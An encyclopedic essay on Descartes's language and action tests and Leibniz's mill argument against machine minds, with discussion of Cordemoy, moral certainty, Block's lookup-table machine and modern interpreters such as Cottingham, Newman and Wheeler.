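# Descartes's Language Test and Leibniz's Mill: Two Early Arguments Against Machine Minds

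## Machines, matter and souls in the seventeenth century

Descartes's language test and Leibniz's mill are two early modern arguments that a machine cannot have a mind. René Descartes (1596–1650), the French philosopher and mathematician, published the first in his *Discourse on the Method* in 1637. He argued that no machine could reply appropriately to whatever people said in its presence, or act sensibly in every situation. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz (1646–1716), the German philosopher and mathematician, gave the best-known version of the second in 1714, in the short work now called the *Monadology*. He imagined a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill, and argued that a visitor inside would find only parts pushing one another, and nothing that could explain a perception.

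Descartes and Leibniz both thought that mechanism explains nearly everything bodies do, including human bodies, and each used his argument to identify what he thought it could not explain. Readers today easily mistake both arguments for hostility to mechanical explanation.

### The mechanical philosophy and what it replaced

The mechanical philosophy is the view that bodies act only through the size, shape and motion of their parts. Its main promoter was the English chemist Robert Boyle (1627–1691). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Boyle* (2002) traces the word "mechanical" to an analogy with machines, in which one part affects another only by touching it. Boyle illustrated the view with a lock and key. When a smith cuts a key to fit a lock, the key gains a power to open it that the bare iron lacked, but the smith has added no new ingredient. The power comes from the fit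 between the shapes of the two pieces of iron.

The scholastics, the university philosophers who taught a Christian version of Aristotle, took hot, cold, wet and dry as basic and used them to explain the other qualities of bodies. Boyle thought that heat and cold themselves needed explaining. He also held that the laws of motion apply to the smallest fragments of matter just as they do to large masses. Leibniz's mill argument depends on that assumption, because if scale makes no difference to the kind of thing that happens, a visitor to the enlarged machine misses nothing that went on in the small one.

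The sharper break concerned life. In the Aristotelian scheme a soul is whatever organises a body so that it lives, and even a cabbage has one. Cottingham (2006), in *Cartesian dualism*, describes a continuum of plants, animals and human beings in which each higher function presupposes the ones below it. Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, set out the grades in his *Summa Theologiae*, in the article *Whether there are to be distinguished five genera of powers*. He sorted souls by how far their work exceeds what mere body can do:

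- The vegetative soul handles nourishment and growth. It works through bodily organs and by means of bodily qualities, as digestion works by heat.
- The sensitive soul perceives. It needs an organ such as the eye, but heat, cold, wetness and dryness only keep the organ in order; they do not do the sensing.
- The rational soul thinks, and for this it uses no bodily organ at all.

According to Aquinas, plants have only vegetative powers. Shellfish also have sensation, animals that travel in search of food also have locomotion, and human beings also have intellect. He counted appetite separately, which gave him five kinds of power: vegetative, sensitive, appetitive, locomotive and intellectual. Descartes later assigned the first four to his machine.

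Newman (2001), *Unmasking Descartes's Case for the Bete Machine Doctrine*, gives clear examples of what these lower souls were supposed to do. On the scholastic account, a heartbeat needs the guidance of a vegetative soul, and a sheep that runs from a wolf needs a sensitive soul, through which it is aware of the wolf. Descartes agreed that such things happen without reasoning, but he denied that they need a soul to direct them. If the arrangement of parts is enough, the lower souls are unnecessary, and on Newman's reading Descartes rejected them on grounds of economy. He explained even death without appealing to a soul's departure. In the *Passions of the Soul* (1649), which Cottingham quotes, he compared a living body to a watch wound up and running, and a corpse to the same watch broken.

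### Clocks, mills and royal fountains

In 1630, a comparison with clockwork suggested much more than the rigid repetition it suggests now, as Riskin shows in *Machines in the Garden*, a chapter of *Renaissance Futurities*. The mechanical rooster on the Strasbourg cathedral clock, built in the 1350s, cocked its head, flapped its wings and crowed on the hour. A clockwork monk from about 1560, sixteen inches high, walked across a table, turned its head and eyes, struck its breast and kissed a crucifix.

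Water drove the larger figures, which stood in the gardens of princes and cardinals. At the Villa d'Este in Tivoli, the essayist Michel de Montaigne heard bronze birds sing until an owl appeared on a rock, then start again when it withdrew. Falling water produced the song by forcing air through small flutes, but the birds seemed to fear the owl. The engineer Salomon de Caus explained how such scenes worked in a book of 1615. In one scene, two jets of water turn a pair of wheels, and valves open and close the jets alternately, so that the wheels reverse and a sea nymph rides back and forth. A third wheel rotates a barrel studded with pins, which work the keys of a small pipe. The diarist John Evelyn later described a barrel with removable pins, a simple form of programming that let the owner set a new tune.

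Some mechanical figures seemed to converse. The fifteenth-century accounts of the castle of Hesdin, in northern France, list a wooden hermit that spoke to visitors and an owl that answered whatever they asked. Presumably a hidden servant supplied the voices. Riskin argues that people of the time found these machines playful and responsive, and that philosophers such as Descartes later led people to associate machinery with soulless routine. If so, Descartes could not take it for granted that machines are unresponsive. His readers had met machines that reacted to them, so he had to explain which reactions no machine could produce.

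Descartes probably saw the best automata firsthand. As a young man he lived for a while at Saint-Germain-en-Laye, according to History Today's *God's Machines*. Henry IV had brought the Francini brothers from Italy to fill the royal gardens there with moving figures, including a Neptune with his trident, an Orpheus playing to the animals, and a Perseus who beheaded a dragon as it rose from the water. Werrett (2001), in *Wonders never cease*, argues that garden machinery supplied the model for Descartes's clockwork view of nature and the human body. Descartes's own text supports this, at least for the body.

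### The man-machine

That text belongs to a larger work on all of physics, which Descartes had nearly finished by the summer of 1633. He withheld the work after learning that the Church had condemned Galileo for teaching that the earth moves. He summarised parts of it in the *Discourse*, and the section on the body appeared in Paris only in 1664, after his death.

In his *Treatise on the Human Being* (better known in English as the *Treatise on Man*), Descartes asks the reader to suppose that God makes a statue of earth as much like us as possible. The statue does not yet have a soul, but God gives it our outward colour and shape and puts inside it everything it needs to walk, eat and breathe.

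In Descartes's account, the heart warms the blood, and the finest particles of the blood travel straight up to the brain. There they filter through the pores of a small gland, the pineal gland, and become what he calls animal spirits, which despite their name are matter, a very fine wind or flame. The spirits pass from the cavities of the brain through the nerves, which are tubes, into the muscles, and move the limbs by changing the muscles' shape. Sensation begins at the sense organs, which are connected to the brain by thin threads inside the nerves. When an object disturbs a thread, the thread tugs open a pore on the brain's inner surface, spirits escape through it towards particular muscles, and the body responds. Newman notes how much Descartes tries to explain this way without any soul, including the tears, wrinkled face and cry that follow a burnt hand.

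Descartes illustrates this scheme with the royal fountains. The nerves correspond to the water pipes, the muscles and tendons to the engines and springs, the animal spirits to the water, and the heart to its source. Breathing is like the motion of a clock or a mill, which a steady flow of water keeps going. Objects that act on the senses are like visitors who unknowingly set the fountain's figures moving by treading on hidden plates in the floor. A bathing Diana hides in the reeds when they approach, and a Neptune comes forward to threaten them if they pursue her. Descartes also remarks that the force of the water can make such machines play instruments or even utter words, depending on how the pipes are laid out. So when he denied machines language a few years later, he cannot have meant that they are unable to produce words.

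He calls the arrangement on which each response depends the disposition of the organs, meaning the particular arrangement of parts that makes a machine respond in a particular way. At the end of the treatise Descartes lists everything that follows from it in the soulless machine:

- digestion, the beating of the heart and arteries, nourishment, growth and breathing;
- waking and sleeping;
- the reception of light, sounds, smells, tastes and heat by the sense organs;
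- the imprinting of "ideas" of these qualities in the common sense (the place where the several senses come together) and the imagination, and their storage in memory;
- the internal movements of appetite and passion;
- the outward movements of the limbs, which suit both the objects present and the traces in memory.

Descartes says that all this follows as naturally as a clock's movements follow from its weights and wheels, and gives no reason to suppose a vegetative or sensitive soul. His list covers all five of Aquinas's kinds of power except intellect. However, an "idea" in the machine is only a pattern that the spirits trace on the surface of the pineal gland, and nothing yet considers it. When God adds a rational soul, that soul will have sensations on the occasion of such patterns, and will feel pain when a violent tug breaks the threads.

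Descartes had shown very little of this by any experimental standard. The *Discourse* works through only the heart and the circulation, and Newman calls the rest little more than a promissory note, which scholastic readers had not much reason to accept. In the treatise, Descartes also writes that memory allows the machine, without a soul, to imitate all the movements that real people make. If it can imitate all of them, it is hard to see why it would fail at conversation, as he later argues it would. Interpreters still disagree about how to reconcile the two texts.

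### Thinking and extended substance

Descartes does place a soul in the human machine, and he compares it to the keeper of the fountains, who stands where all the pipes meet and can start, stop or redirect the flow. The comparison reflects his view, now called substance dualism, that there are two basic kinds of created thing. Extended substance, or matter, takes up space and is the same stuff throughout the universe, in stones, sheep and human brains. Thinking substance, or mind, has no size, shape or position, and its whole nature is to think, which for Descartes includes being conscious. A human being is a mind and a body closely joined. Descartes therefore uses "soul" to mean only "mind", and the soul is no longer responsible for digestion, growth or keeping the body alive. Cottingham separates the metaphysical arguments for dualism, which seem designed to rule out even the possibility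 that it is false, from Descartes's scientific discussions of the mind, which are less dogmatic and give more weight to observation. The language test belongs with the scientific discussions.

### Leibniz's simple substances

Leibniz accepted most of this physics. In July 1686 he told the theologian Antoine Arnauld that he was "as corpuscular as one can be" in explaining particular phenomena, in a letter quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Boyle*. He disagreed about what ultimately exists. Anything extended has a left half and a right half, each half has halves of its own, and the division never ends. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gottfried Leibniz* reconstructs his argument, a complex thing is real only if its parts are real, and dividing pure matter never reaches parts whose reality does not depend on further parts. Leibniz concluded that there must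 be things with no parts at all, which he called simple substances, or monads.

Strickland explains in *The Monadology* that a monad has no shape or extension because it has no parts. It cannot come into being by assembly or perish by falling apart. Nothing outside can alter it, since there is nothing inside to rearrange, so all its changes arise from within. The mathematician Leonhard Euler objected in 1746 that no number of unextended things could add up to an extended body. Strickland thinks Euler misunderstood the word "aggregate". For Leibniz, an aggregate is many things that a mind takes together as one, as a shepherd takes many sheep as a flock, and a body is an appearance that rests on real monads. This answers Euler's charge of contradiction, but Leibniz never explains in his *Monadology* how bodies result from monads.

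Monads have perceptions, which for Leibniz are states, conscious or not, in which one simple substance represents many things. He held that every monad represents the entire universe at every moment, almost all of it confusedly, so that a person's mind is now representing each grain of sand on Mars. He called consciousness of one's own perceptions "apperception" and wrote that it is "not given to all souls, nor at all times to a given soul" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). In his view, someone in a faint or a dreamless sleep perceives without apperceiving.

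Leibniz then ranked monads. Bare monads have only confused perceptions, animal souls have sensation and memory, and minds have reason and can think of themselves as "I". This ranking resembles the old scholastic hierarchy, except that even the lowest members now have perception. It is less clear where apperception begins. In one passage Leibniz says that a wild boar apperceives a person who shouts at it, but elsewhere in the same book he ties consciousness to a personal identity that animals lack. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy proposes that he denied animals only consciousness of self.

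Perception, as Leibniz defines it, is much more widespread than conscious experience. When he uses the mill to argue that mechanism cannot explain perception, the puzzle he has in mind may therefore be how one thing can represent many.

### Behaviour and explanation

The texts span almost eighty years. Descartes stated his tests in the *Discourse* of 1637 and returned to speech and animals in letters to the Marquess of Newcastle in 1646 and to the English philosopher Henry More in 1649. Leibniz took up machines and perception in replies to the critic Pierre Bayle in 1702, in the *New Essays on Human Understanding*, finished in 1704, and in the *Monadology* of 1714.

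Descartes argues that machines cannot produce some human behaviour. He considers the machine from outside, and because he already explains so much of life mechanically, he has only a few abilities left to treat as evidence of a mind. A machine that talked and acted as people do would therefore seriously weaken his argument. Leibniz argues that mechanism cannot explain perception. He supposes a machine whose structure makes it think and perceive, imagines going inside, and asks what among the moving parts could account for this. A fluent machine would not answer his question, because one would still have to show how parts that push one another could add up to a perception.

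## Descartes's language test and action test

Descartes introduces his two tests in Part Five of the *Discourse*, just after summarising his unpublished treatise's account of a human body without a soul. He first imagines a machine with the organs and outward shape of a monkey, and says we could not tell it from a real monkey. But he thinks two signs would distinguish a machine in human shape from a real person, even if it imitated our actions as closely as is practically possible. These are how it used words and how it coped with the variety of ordinary life. He states each test in only a sentence or two, so much of their interpretation depends on his exact wording.

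### The machine that speaks when touched

Descartes says that no machine could use words or other signs as we do when we declare our thoughts to others. He concedes that a machine could talk. In Massey's translation, which appears with the French in *Descartes's two tests for mind (and especially for animal mind)*, the machine might even produce words that suit what someone does to it. It might ask what you want to say to it if you touch it in one place, and cry out that you are hurting it if you touch it in another.

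Descartes does not count the machine's cry of pain as speech, even though it suits the occasion and a bystander might believe it. The builder has paired one touch with one sentence, so the touch brings out the cry just as a visitor's foot on a hidden plate brings out the mechanical Neptune. The machine would have cried out the same way if the visitor had only been brushing off a fly.

Descartes says that a machine cannot arrange words *diversement* (in different ways) to answer *au sens de tout ce qui se dira en sa présence* (the meaning of everything that will be said in its presence). Arranging words takes more than a stock of finished phrases. The requirement to answer the meaning matters because speech reaches a machine only as motion. One motion can trigger one response, but a request can be worded in hundreds of ways, and the right answer to the same words can depend on what came before.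 Because the machine must respond to everything that will be said, its builder cannot choose the subject or see the questions beforehand.

A mechanical porter at a house in Leiden might be built so that the sound of certain questions triggers certain answers. When a visitor asks whether the master is at home, it replies, "He left for Utrecht this morning." When the visitor asks when he will be back, it replies, "On Thursday, if the roads are dry." Neither answer gives the visitor cause for suspicion. Then he remarks that it has rained all week and asks whether there is any point in coming on Thursday. Even the slowest human porter would tell him probably not, but the word "Thursday" triggers the same reply as before, "On Thursday, if the roads are dry." To do better, the machine would have to combine its own last remark with the news about the rain and draw the conclusion. The builder can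 add a reply for that question too, but the visitor can then think of another.

Descartes sets the standard at what the dullest men (*les hommes les plus hébétés*) can do. In the modernised translation at Early Modern Texts, he adds that even madmen can put words together to make their thoughts understood, and that people born deaf usually invent signs for those they live with. The test therefore does not require eloquence, learning or even a voice. A machine's failure can't be excused as mere stupidity, since stupid people pass. Descartes thinks speech takes very little reason, so he concludes that animals, which cannot speak at all, have no reason, rather than less than humans have.

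The argument of the language test, with the missing steps filled in, runs as follows.

1. Any human being, however dull, can arrange words to answer the meaning of whatever people say nearby. (An observation, though a sweeping one.)
2. Machines can utter words, including words that suit a particular touch. (An observation about speaking figures, which Descartes extends a little.)
3. A machine responds only as the disposition of its organs makes it respond, and each suitable response needs a disposition of its own. (An assumption about machines.)
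4. People may say so many different things that no machine could have a disposition for each. (Partly an observation about talk, partly a guess at how much a machine can hold.)
5. So no machine can answer the meaning of everything that people say in its presence.

In the sentences on language, Descartes gives no reason why a machine must fail. He says only that we can conceive of a machine that cries out when touched, but not of one that arranges words to answer whatever is said to it. He states the assumption about dispositions a few lines later, when he turns to action. The fourth premise is a reconstruction.

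The test could support two inferences. If the observation about human beings is right, a human-shaped thing that cannot converse is not a human being. If the assumption about machines is right, a thing that can converse is not a mere machine. Descartes explicitly offers only the first inference, since he is describing ways to recognise that machines are not real people. Newman argues in *Unmasking Descartes's Case for the Bete Machine Doctrine* that Descartes intended only this inference, so the tests can reveal that something is a machine, but passing them does not establish that it has a mind. Most commentators, including Cottingham, take the tests to work both ways.

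Even for the first inference, failure to converse is evidence of a machine only when youth, illness or injury does not explain it. Newborn babies cannot converse, and neither can some people with severe brain injuries.

### Reason as a universal instrument

In the action test, Descartes allows that machines might do many things as well as we do, or better, but he argues that they would inevitably fail at others. These failures would show that they acted from the arrangement of their parts and not from understanding. He says reason is a universal instrument that serves in every situation, whereas a machine's parts need a particular arrangement for each action. For example, a person who has never seen a flooded cellar can work out what to do about it with the same capacity she used to settle a quarrel the day before, but a machine built for quarrels would need further parts to deal with the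 cellar. Descartes concludes that it is "morally impossible", meaning too improbable to take seriously in practice, for one machine to have enough parts to handle every situation in life.

Wheeler (2008), in *God's Machines: Descartes on the Mechanization of Mind*, shows that Descartes had in mind a more capable machine than the Leiden porter, which is a simple table of inputs and outputs. In Descartes's physiology, the animal spirits reshape the brain as they flow through it, so what has happened to a body changes how it responds later. Wheeler therefore describes the Cartesian machine as an integrated collection of special-purpose subsystems, each of which can adapt and even learn a little, but only within its own range of tasks. A porter built this way could perhaps learn to recognize a regular visitor's voice, but it could not use what it had learned at the door to work in the kitchen.

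Descartes later compares animals that outdo us at particular tasks to a clock. A clock consists only of wheels and springs, yet it counts the hours and measures time more accurately than we can with all our intelligence. Nobody supposes that it understands time, so excellence at one task is no evidence of a mind. Descartes adds that if it were, whatever excelled at one task would have more mind than any of us and would beat us at everything.

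Newman reconstructs this way of arguing as a reduction to absurdity. Suppose that a clock keeps time by reasoning. Reason serves in every situation, so the clock should also show some sense in other matters, as far as its parts permit. Its inability to walk doesn't count against the supposition, because it lacks the parts for walking. But it can strike or stay silent, and a clock that reasoned might stay silent when someone in the house was ill. It strikes anyway, so we reject the supposition. On this argument, doing one thing very well while failing at others that its parts allow is a sign that a thing works by mechanism rather than reason.

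The premises are these.

1. Human beings act sensibly across all the situations of ordinary life. (An observation.)
2. They do so by means of reason, a single capacity that serves in every situation. (An assumption about the mind, which Descartes offers to explain the observation.)
3. A machine needs a particular disposition of its organs for each particular action. (An assumption about machines.)
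4. Life presents too many different situations for any one machine to have all the dispositions it would need. (An estimate, which is why the impossibility is only moral.)
5. So any machine will fail somewhere, however well it does elsewhere.

Every machine Descartes knew of, such as clocks that told the time and fountains that played their scenes, supported the third premise. But the premise was a generalisation from the machines of his day, and Wheeler points out that the digital computer, one device that can run any number of procedures, later changed what people meant by a machine. In *What Computers Can't Do*, his critique of artificial intelligence, Dreyfus credits Descartes with being the first to suggest that a finite-state machine, a device with a fixed number of possible conditions, is inadequate to human behaviour. On Dreyfus's reading, the argument depends on how many dispositions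 a machine can hold, while on Wheeler's it depends on how specialised they are. Descartes's wording supports both readings, since his argument needs the dispositions to be narrow and also too few. It would not rule out a machine with a few very general mechanisms or, at least in principle, one with an enormous number of narrow ones.

The claim that reason is universal has its own difficulty, because people's abilities are uneven too. A fine surgeon may be hopeless with money. If reason is universal, it is not obvious why, and a strict judge might take her for a machine. Wheeler notes an ambiguity between a truly universal instrument, which would have to work in any situation, and one that works in "all kinds of situations", which ordinarily means only a great many. The weaker sense fits human beings better, but it also makes the machine's task easier, since a large collection of special mechanisms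 might cover a great many situations without covering all of them.

Erion (2001), in *The Cartesian Test for Automatism*, reads the action test as a test of common sense, whereas interpreters had traditionally read it as a test of whether an agent acts on principles. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025) explain in *Can Machines Philosophize?* that by common sense Erion means the ability to do what even the most simple-minded adult can do. On this reading the surgeon passes, because plenty of people fail at the same things she does. The reading applies the standard of the dullest human to action as well as language. Descartes does not state that standard for action, but without it nearly everyone would fail the test.

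### One test or two

The names "language test" and "action test" come from Gunderson's *Descartes, La Mettrie, Language, And Machines* (1964), which treats the two as distinct. Descartes numbers them first and second. According to Wheeler, the philosopher Bernard Williams also found two separate human abilities in the passage, one to produce new and fitting speech and the other to adapt behaviour to circumstances.

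Wheeler thinks the language test is a special case of the action test, since conversation is one of the many things people do, and one that varies endlessly with the situation. His evidence is that when Descartes explains why machines fall short, he mentions only organs, actions and the contingencies of life, not language. Newman's account has a similar structure. He distinguishes linguistic from non-linguistic unmaskings, and bases both on the thesis that reason is a universal instrument.

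Wheeler seems right about the argument. Without the claim about dispositions, the language test is supported only by Descartes's report of what he can and cannot conceive. Gunderson's distinction is still worth keeping, because the procedures differ. One can give the language test to someone who cannot move. The action test requires watching what a thing does over an extended period, and one could apply it to someone who never spoke. The results might also differ, since a thing might be able to explain how to tie a knot but be unable to tie one, which would count against it only on the action test.

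### Giving fitting answers and declaring thoughts

Descartes gives two descriptions of the linguistic ability he thinks machines lack, and they are not equivalent. He speaks first of using signs to declare our thoughts to others, and then of answering the meaning of whatever is said. *Descartes's two tests for mind (and especially for animal mind)* calls the first formulation intuitive and uncritical, and the second critical. On the second, the test is whether the subject can give an appropriate verbal response to anything that anyone might say to it.

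Newman emphasizes declaring. He points to the French word *pour* ("in order to") in Descartes's remark that we use words in order to tell others what we think. On Newman's reading, Descartes denies that a machine could use words for that purpose, because it has no thoughts to tell, but does not deny that it could produce very sophisticated language. Carchidi (2024), in *Creative Minds Like Ours?*, keeps both ideas and finds three demands in the passage: the machine must speak intelligibly, express a thought of its own volition, and fit its words to what others have said.

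A speaker can declare thoughts without giving fitting answers, and the reverse also seems possible. An old man who talks only about his bad knee, whatever anyone asks him, is declaring his thoughts but not answering anyone. A mechanical porter with enough stored replies might answer every caller without having anything of its own to say. An observer can check whether the answers fit, but it is much harder to check whether the speaker means to declare anything, and unprompted speech does not settle it. Newman takes Descartes to be looking for speech that no present stimulus prompts, a freedom that Chomsky later counted among three features of ordinary language use. But Newman also grants that a clever builder could make a machine that sometimes started conversations.

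If the test requires only fitting answers, anyone can administer it and a machine could in principle pass. A reader who also requires the speaker to declare thoughts can still deny that a machine speaks, however well it answers, but then no conversation could settle the matter. On the usual reading, Descartes did not need to choose between these two versions of the test, because he did not expect anything without thoughts to answer everything aptly.

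### Cordemoy's signs of another mind

Géraud de Cordemoy (1626–1684), a Paris lawyer and follower of Descartes, expanded the language test into a treatise, *A Philosophical Discourse Concerning Speech, Conformable to the Cartesian Principles* (1668). Where Descartes wanted to know how one would detect a machine in human shape, Cordemoy asks how he can be sure that any of the human bodies around him has a soul. He resolves not to believe it as long as the arrangement of their organs could explain what they do.

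By that rule, the fact that these bodies eat, sleep, seek warmth and run from danger proves nothing. Cordemoy is more impressed when they act against their own preservation, leaving food and shelter to go where they will almost certainly die, because he cannot explain this by a mechanical agreement between their brains and the objects around them. This is not strong evidence, since moths also fly into candles, and Cordemoy himself relies more on words.

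He grants, as Descartes did, that a machine could pronounce words. But if its pipes open in a settled order, the first word must always be followed by the usual ones, whereas the words he hears from other people are hardly ever followed by the same words twice. Echoes and parrots fail for a related reason. "To speak, is not to repeat the same words," he writes, but to utter other words that suit them. He ranks the parrot below the echo as an imitator of people, because an echo returns only what someone has just said, while a parrot repeats its phrases when nobody has said them. Smiles and cries do not count either, because the state of the body alone could cause them.

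Cordemoy then lists what would make it unreasonable to go on doubting. He would have to find that the other bodies make signs that

- have nothing to do with the state they are in or with their preservation;
- agree with the signs he has made to express his own thoughts;
- give him ideas he did not have before, which bear on what he already had in mind;
- connect closely with his own signs as the exchange goes on.

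The porter in Leiden meets some of these conditions for a while. It tells the visitor something new and relevant, that the master has gone to Utrecht. But it fails the last condition, which requires each sign to follow from the one before.

The treatise describes two further behaviors that are harder to reproduce with prepared answers. Cordemoy finds that he can agree with certain people to give a word an unusual meaning, and that afterwards only they seem to understand him. He thinks that making such an agreement takes reason. He also notices that some of these bodies, after giving every sign of understanding him, turn out to have meant to deceive him. A machine could utter a false sentence, but the deceit would be its builder's. To deceive on his own account, a speaker must be able to signal something other than what he thinks, which he can't do with a cry that simply follows the state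 of his body.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Géraud de Cordemoy* quotes the historian Leonora Rosenfield's view that Cordemoy developed the argument so fully that later authors seem to have treated it as the last word. He added a great deal to the evidence, but his case against the engine still depends on Descartes's assumption that a machine whose organs have a settled order can never change that order. If a machine could rearrange its own words to suit what it heard, Cordemoy would have to rely on the agreements and the deceptions instead.

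## How impossible Descartes thought a reasoning machine was

Descartes wrote that it is "morally impossible" for one machine to have enough different organs to act as reason makes us act, but he did not claim to have proved that a machine could never do so. "Morally" here refers to a grade of certainty, not to ethics. He distinguished two such grades earlier in the *Discourse* and explained the distinction more fully seven years later.

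### Moral and metaphysical certainty

In Part Four of *A Discourse on Method* (John Veitch's translation), Descartes says we have a "moral assurance" that we have bodies and that stars and an earth exist, and that it would be extravagant to doubt these things. But he says we lack metaphysical certainty of them, because a sleeper can seem to have a different body and see different stars. He thinks nothing can remove this doubt until he has proved that God exists.

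In *Principles of Philosophy* (1644), Descartes calls a belief morally certain if it is sure enough for everyday purposes, although God could make it false. People who have never visited Rome are sure that it is a town in Italy, yet everyone who told them so could have been lying. His other example is a coded message. A reader guesses that each letter stands for the next one in the alphabet, and the result makes good sense. Some other code might turn the same letters into a different message, but this is hardly credible, especially if the message is long.

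Absolute, or metaphysical, certainty requires us to see that a thing could not be false, as we do in mathematical demonstrations. Descartes rests this certainty on God, who would not give us a faculty that misleads us even when we use it properly. With that guarantee, he also counts the existence of material things as absolutely certain, so our belief in the earth and stars has more than the moral assurance described in Part Four.

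Impossibility has the same two grades. Something is morally impossible if it is so improbable that we may rule it out in everyday life, and metaphysically impossible if the natures of the things involved rule it out under any circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes’ Modal Metaphysics* quotes a passage in which Descartes says that the only things God cannot do are those that involve a contradiction in our concepts. (He also thought that God freely created the necessary truths, which makes the ultimate source of such limits harder to state.) A machine with an enormous number of organs involves no such contradiction.

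Some English readers miss this because the standard Cambridge translation has "for all practical purposes impossible". *Descartes, Divine Veracity, and Moral Certainty* (2005) objects that this paraphrase hides Descartes's technical expression, "morally impossible". The article also notes that Descartes appeals to God's truthfulness to prove that the external world exists, but not to prove that other people have minds. It suggests that he avoided the second argument to protect his view that animals are machines, since we are naturally inclined to believe that animals feel too. Ignace-Gaston Pardies, a French Jesuit, raised this problem in 1672. He wrote that if animals were pure machines, God would be deceiving us like a conjuror whose walking, talking puppets we take for little men. If the article is right, our belief that the people we talk to have minds is only morally certain, like the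 belief that Rome is in Italy.

### Counting the replies

Descartes does not say how many organs a machine would need, but a short calculation shows how quickly the number grows if each remark requires its own stored reply.

With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there are 1,000^20, or 10^60, possible strings for a remark exactly 20 words long. The earth contains roughly 10^50 atoms, so a machine that stored the reply to each string in a single atom would need the atoms of about ten billion earths.

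Most of these strings are gibberish and need no reply. Suppose that only ten words could sensibly come next at each point. That leaves 10^20 remarks, and a builder who installed a billion replies every second would still need more than 3,000 years. The finished machine could then answer each remark only in isolation. But the mechanical porter in Leiden failed because the right answer to a question depended on what it had said before and on the rain. The builder would need 10^40 replies to cover every pair of remarks and 10^60 to cover every sequence of three.

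All these numbers are finite, and Descartes thought matter could be divided without end. In his physics, God could fit 10^60 mechanisms into a human skull, although each would be about a hundred-billionth as wide as an atom. No human builder could do this, and the word "morally" allows for such cases.

The calculation assumes that a machine has a separate disposition for every reply. A machine that worked out its replies by combining the meanings of the 1,000 words according to rules might need only thousands of parts. Alan Turing's universal machine of 1936, a device that can follow any procedure we can write out for it, made this alternative familiar. The huge numbers therefore support Descartes only if he is also right that a machine needs a particular arrangement for each action.

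### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block uses a machine with stored replies to argue for a different conclusion. He considers the proposal that a thing has conversational intelligence if it is disposed to answer sensibly any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be". Descartes's test sets almost the same standard, and Block's machine meets it for an hour.

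The machine's programmers first list every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one of the two parties always replies sensibly.

1. A judge types a remark.
2. The machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with that remark, and types the next line.
3. The judge types an answer.
4. The machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines so far, types the line that follows them, and continues in the same way until the hour is up.

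This machine would not make the porter's mistake, because the conversation it looked up would include both the rain and the promise to return on Thursday, and the next line would fit both.

The list is finite, because people can type only so much in an hour. But if the two parties together typed 2,000 words from a vocabulary of 1,000, there would be 10^6,000 strings to sort through. The observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms, so nobody could build the machine. Block needs it only to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. He thinks the machine would have no intelligence, even though its replies would be as sensible as a person's. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

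Block accepts that something can be intelligent even if its processing is unfamiliar. He imagines Martians who trade with us and write for our journals, but whose psychology works on different principles from ours, and he says it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He objects to the machine because it looks up its answers. *Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. One obvious defect in that behaviour is that the machine has nothing to say after an hour. Still, its programmers could in principle make the list long enough for a human lifetime, and it would remain finite.

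Descartes could accept Block's example without giving up his own argument. The table is metaphysically possible but morally impossible, so if we ever meet something that answers whatever we say, we can be sure it does not work from a table. We cannot yet conclude that it has a mind, because it could be another kind of machine.

### Cottingham's empirical bet

According to Cottingham, Descartes was judging how many mechanisms could fit into a body, and he knew he might be wrong. In 1639 Descartes told his friend Marin Mersenne that he had been dissecting for eleven years and that hardly any doctor had looked so closely. Everything he saw in the heart, nerves and muscles worked by simple pushing and pulling. He could not see how something as small as the brain could hold enough of these mechanisms to produce the endless variety of human speech. He therefore invoked a soul to explain what the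 mechanisms could not, much as some people invoke God to fill the gaps in physics.

On this reading, Descartes's conclusion is overwhelmingly probable given what he knew, but new evidence could overturn it. Cottingham doubts that the conclusion could survive the discovery that the cerebral cortex has more than ten billion neural connections. He adds that even chess machines respond appropriately to an indefinite range of moves, often in ways their programmers could not have predicted.

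The number of connections is less damaging to Descartes's argument than it looks. The lower estimate above was 10^20 replies to single remarks, so if each of the brain's ten billion (10^10) connections held one reply, the brain would fall short by a factor of ten billion. The brain manages because its connections work together, so the same ones help produce many different sentences. A chess machine likewise calculates its moves instead of storing one for every position. If Descartes lost the bet, it was mainly because he thought each action needed its own arrangement of parts, and only secondarily because he underestimated the number of parts.

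Cottingham also argues that Descartes had no right to be so confident about the limits of matter. Descartes explained gravity by a "subtle matter" whose particles push things towards the centre of the earth. When a correspondent mistook these particles for the dust floating in the air, Descartes replied scornfully that they were far smaller than the particles of air, which are themselves far smaller than dust. Since he relied on particles that small, he could not easily maintain that the brain had no room for the mechanisms of speech.

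### Newman's mindless imitator

Newman draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact about Descartes's physics. In *Unmasking Descartes's Case for the Bete Machine Doctrine*, he argues that because Descartes thought matter was endlessly divisible, he probably did not underestimate how far machinery could be miniaturised. Newman therefore doubts that Descartes meant to set a limit on what every possible machine could appear to do.

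Newman separates two claims in Part Five. The strict claim is about how a machine produces its behaviour. However many parts a machine has, it has no thoughts to declare, so it cannot speak or do anything else for an end of its own. The second claim is only practical and is about the behaviour itself. A machine built like a human being, with two legs, two hands and a human way of making sounds, could not in practice have enough dispositions to imitate everything that reason enables us to do. God could build a more complex machine that did imitate it all, but it would still mean nothing by its words.

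This reading depends on the idea that two different causes can produce the same behaviour. Newman gives the example of a row of dominoes, in which the last one falls the same way whether a lever or a person pushed the first. Descartes similarly says in the *Principles* that a craftsman could make two equally reliable clocks that looked exactly alike from the outside but had entirely different mechanisms. He also warns against concluding that an explanation describes how nature actually works because it fits what we observe.

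Newman's reading would also reconcile the *Discourse* with the remark in the *Treatise on Man* about a soulless machine that imitates all our movements. If Newman is right, Descartes thought all along that a machine could imitate us but could not genuinely mean anything. In the treatise he also says that a machine made by God may be capable of more kinds of movement than he can imagine. Newman infers that some machines might be too complex for any human test to expose, and that the two tests work only on simpler ones.

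His explanation of the practical claim is less convincing. Descartes does describe machines that resemble our bodies, but having two legs and a human voice does not explain why a machine would run out of things to say, since a human voice can utter any sentence. Descartes says the machine would lack a sufficient variety of organs, which sounds like a limit on its internal machinery.

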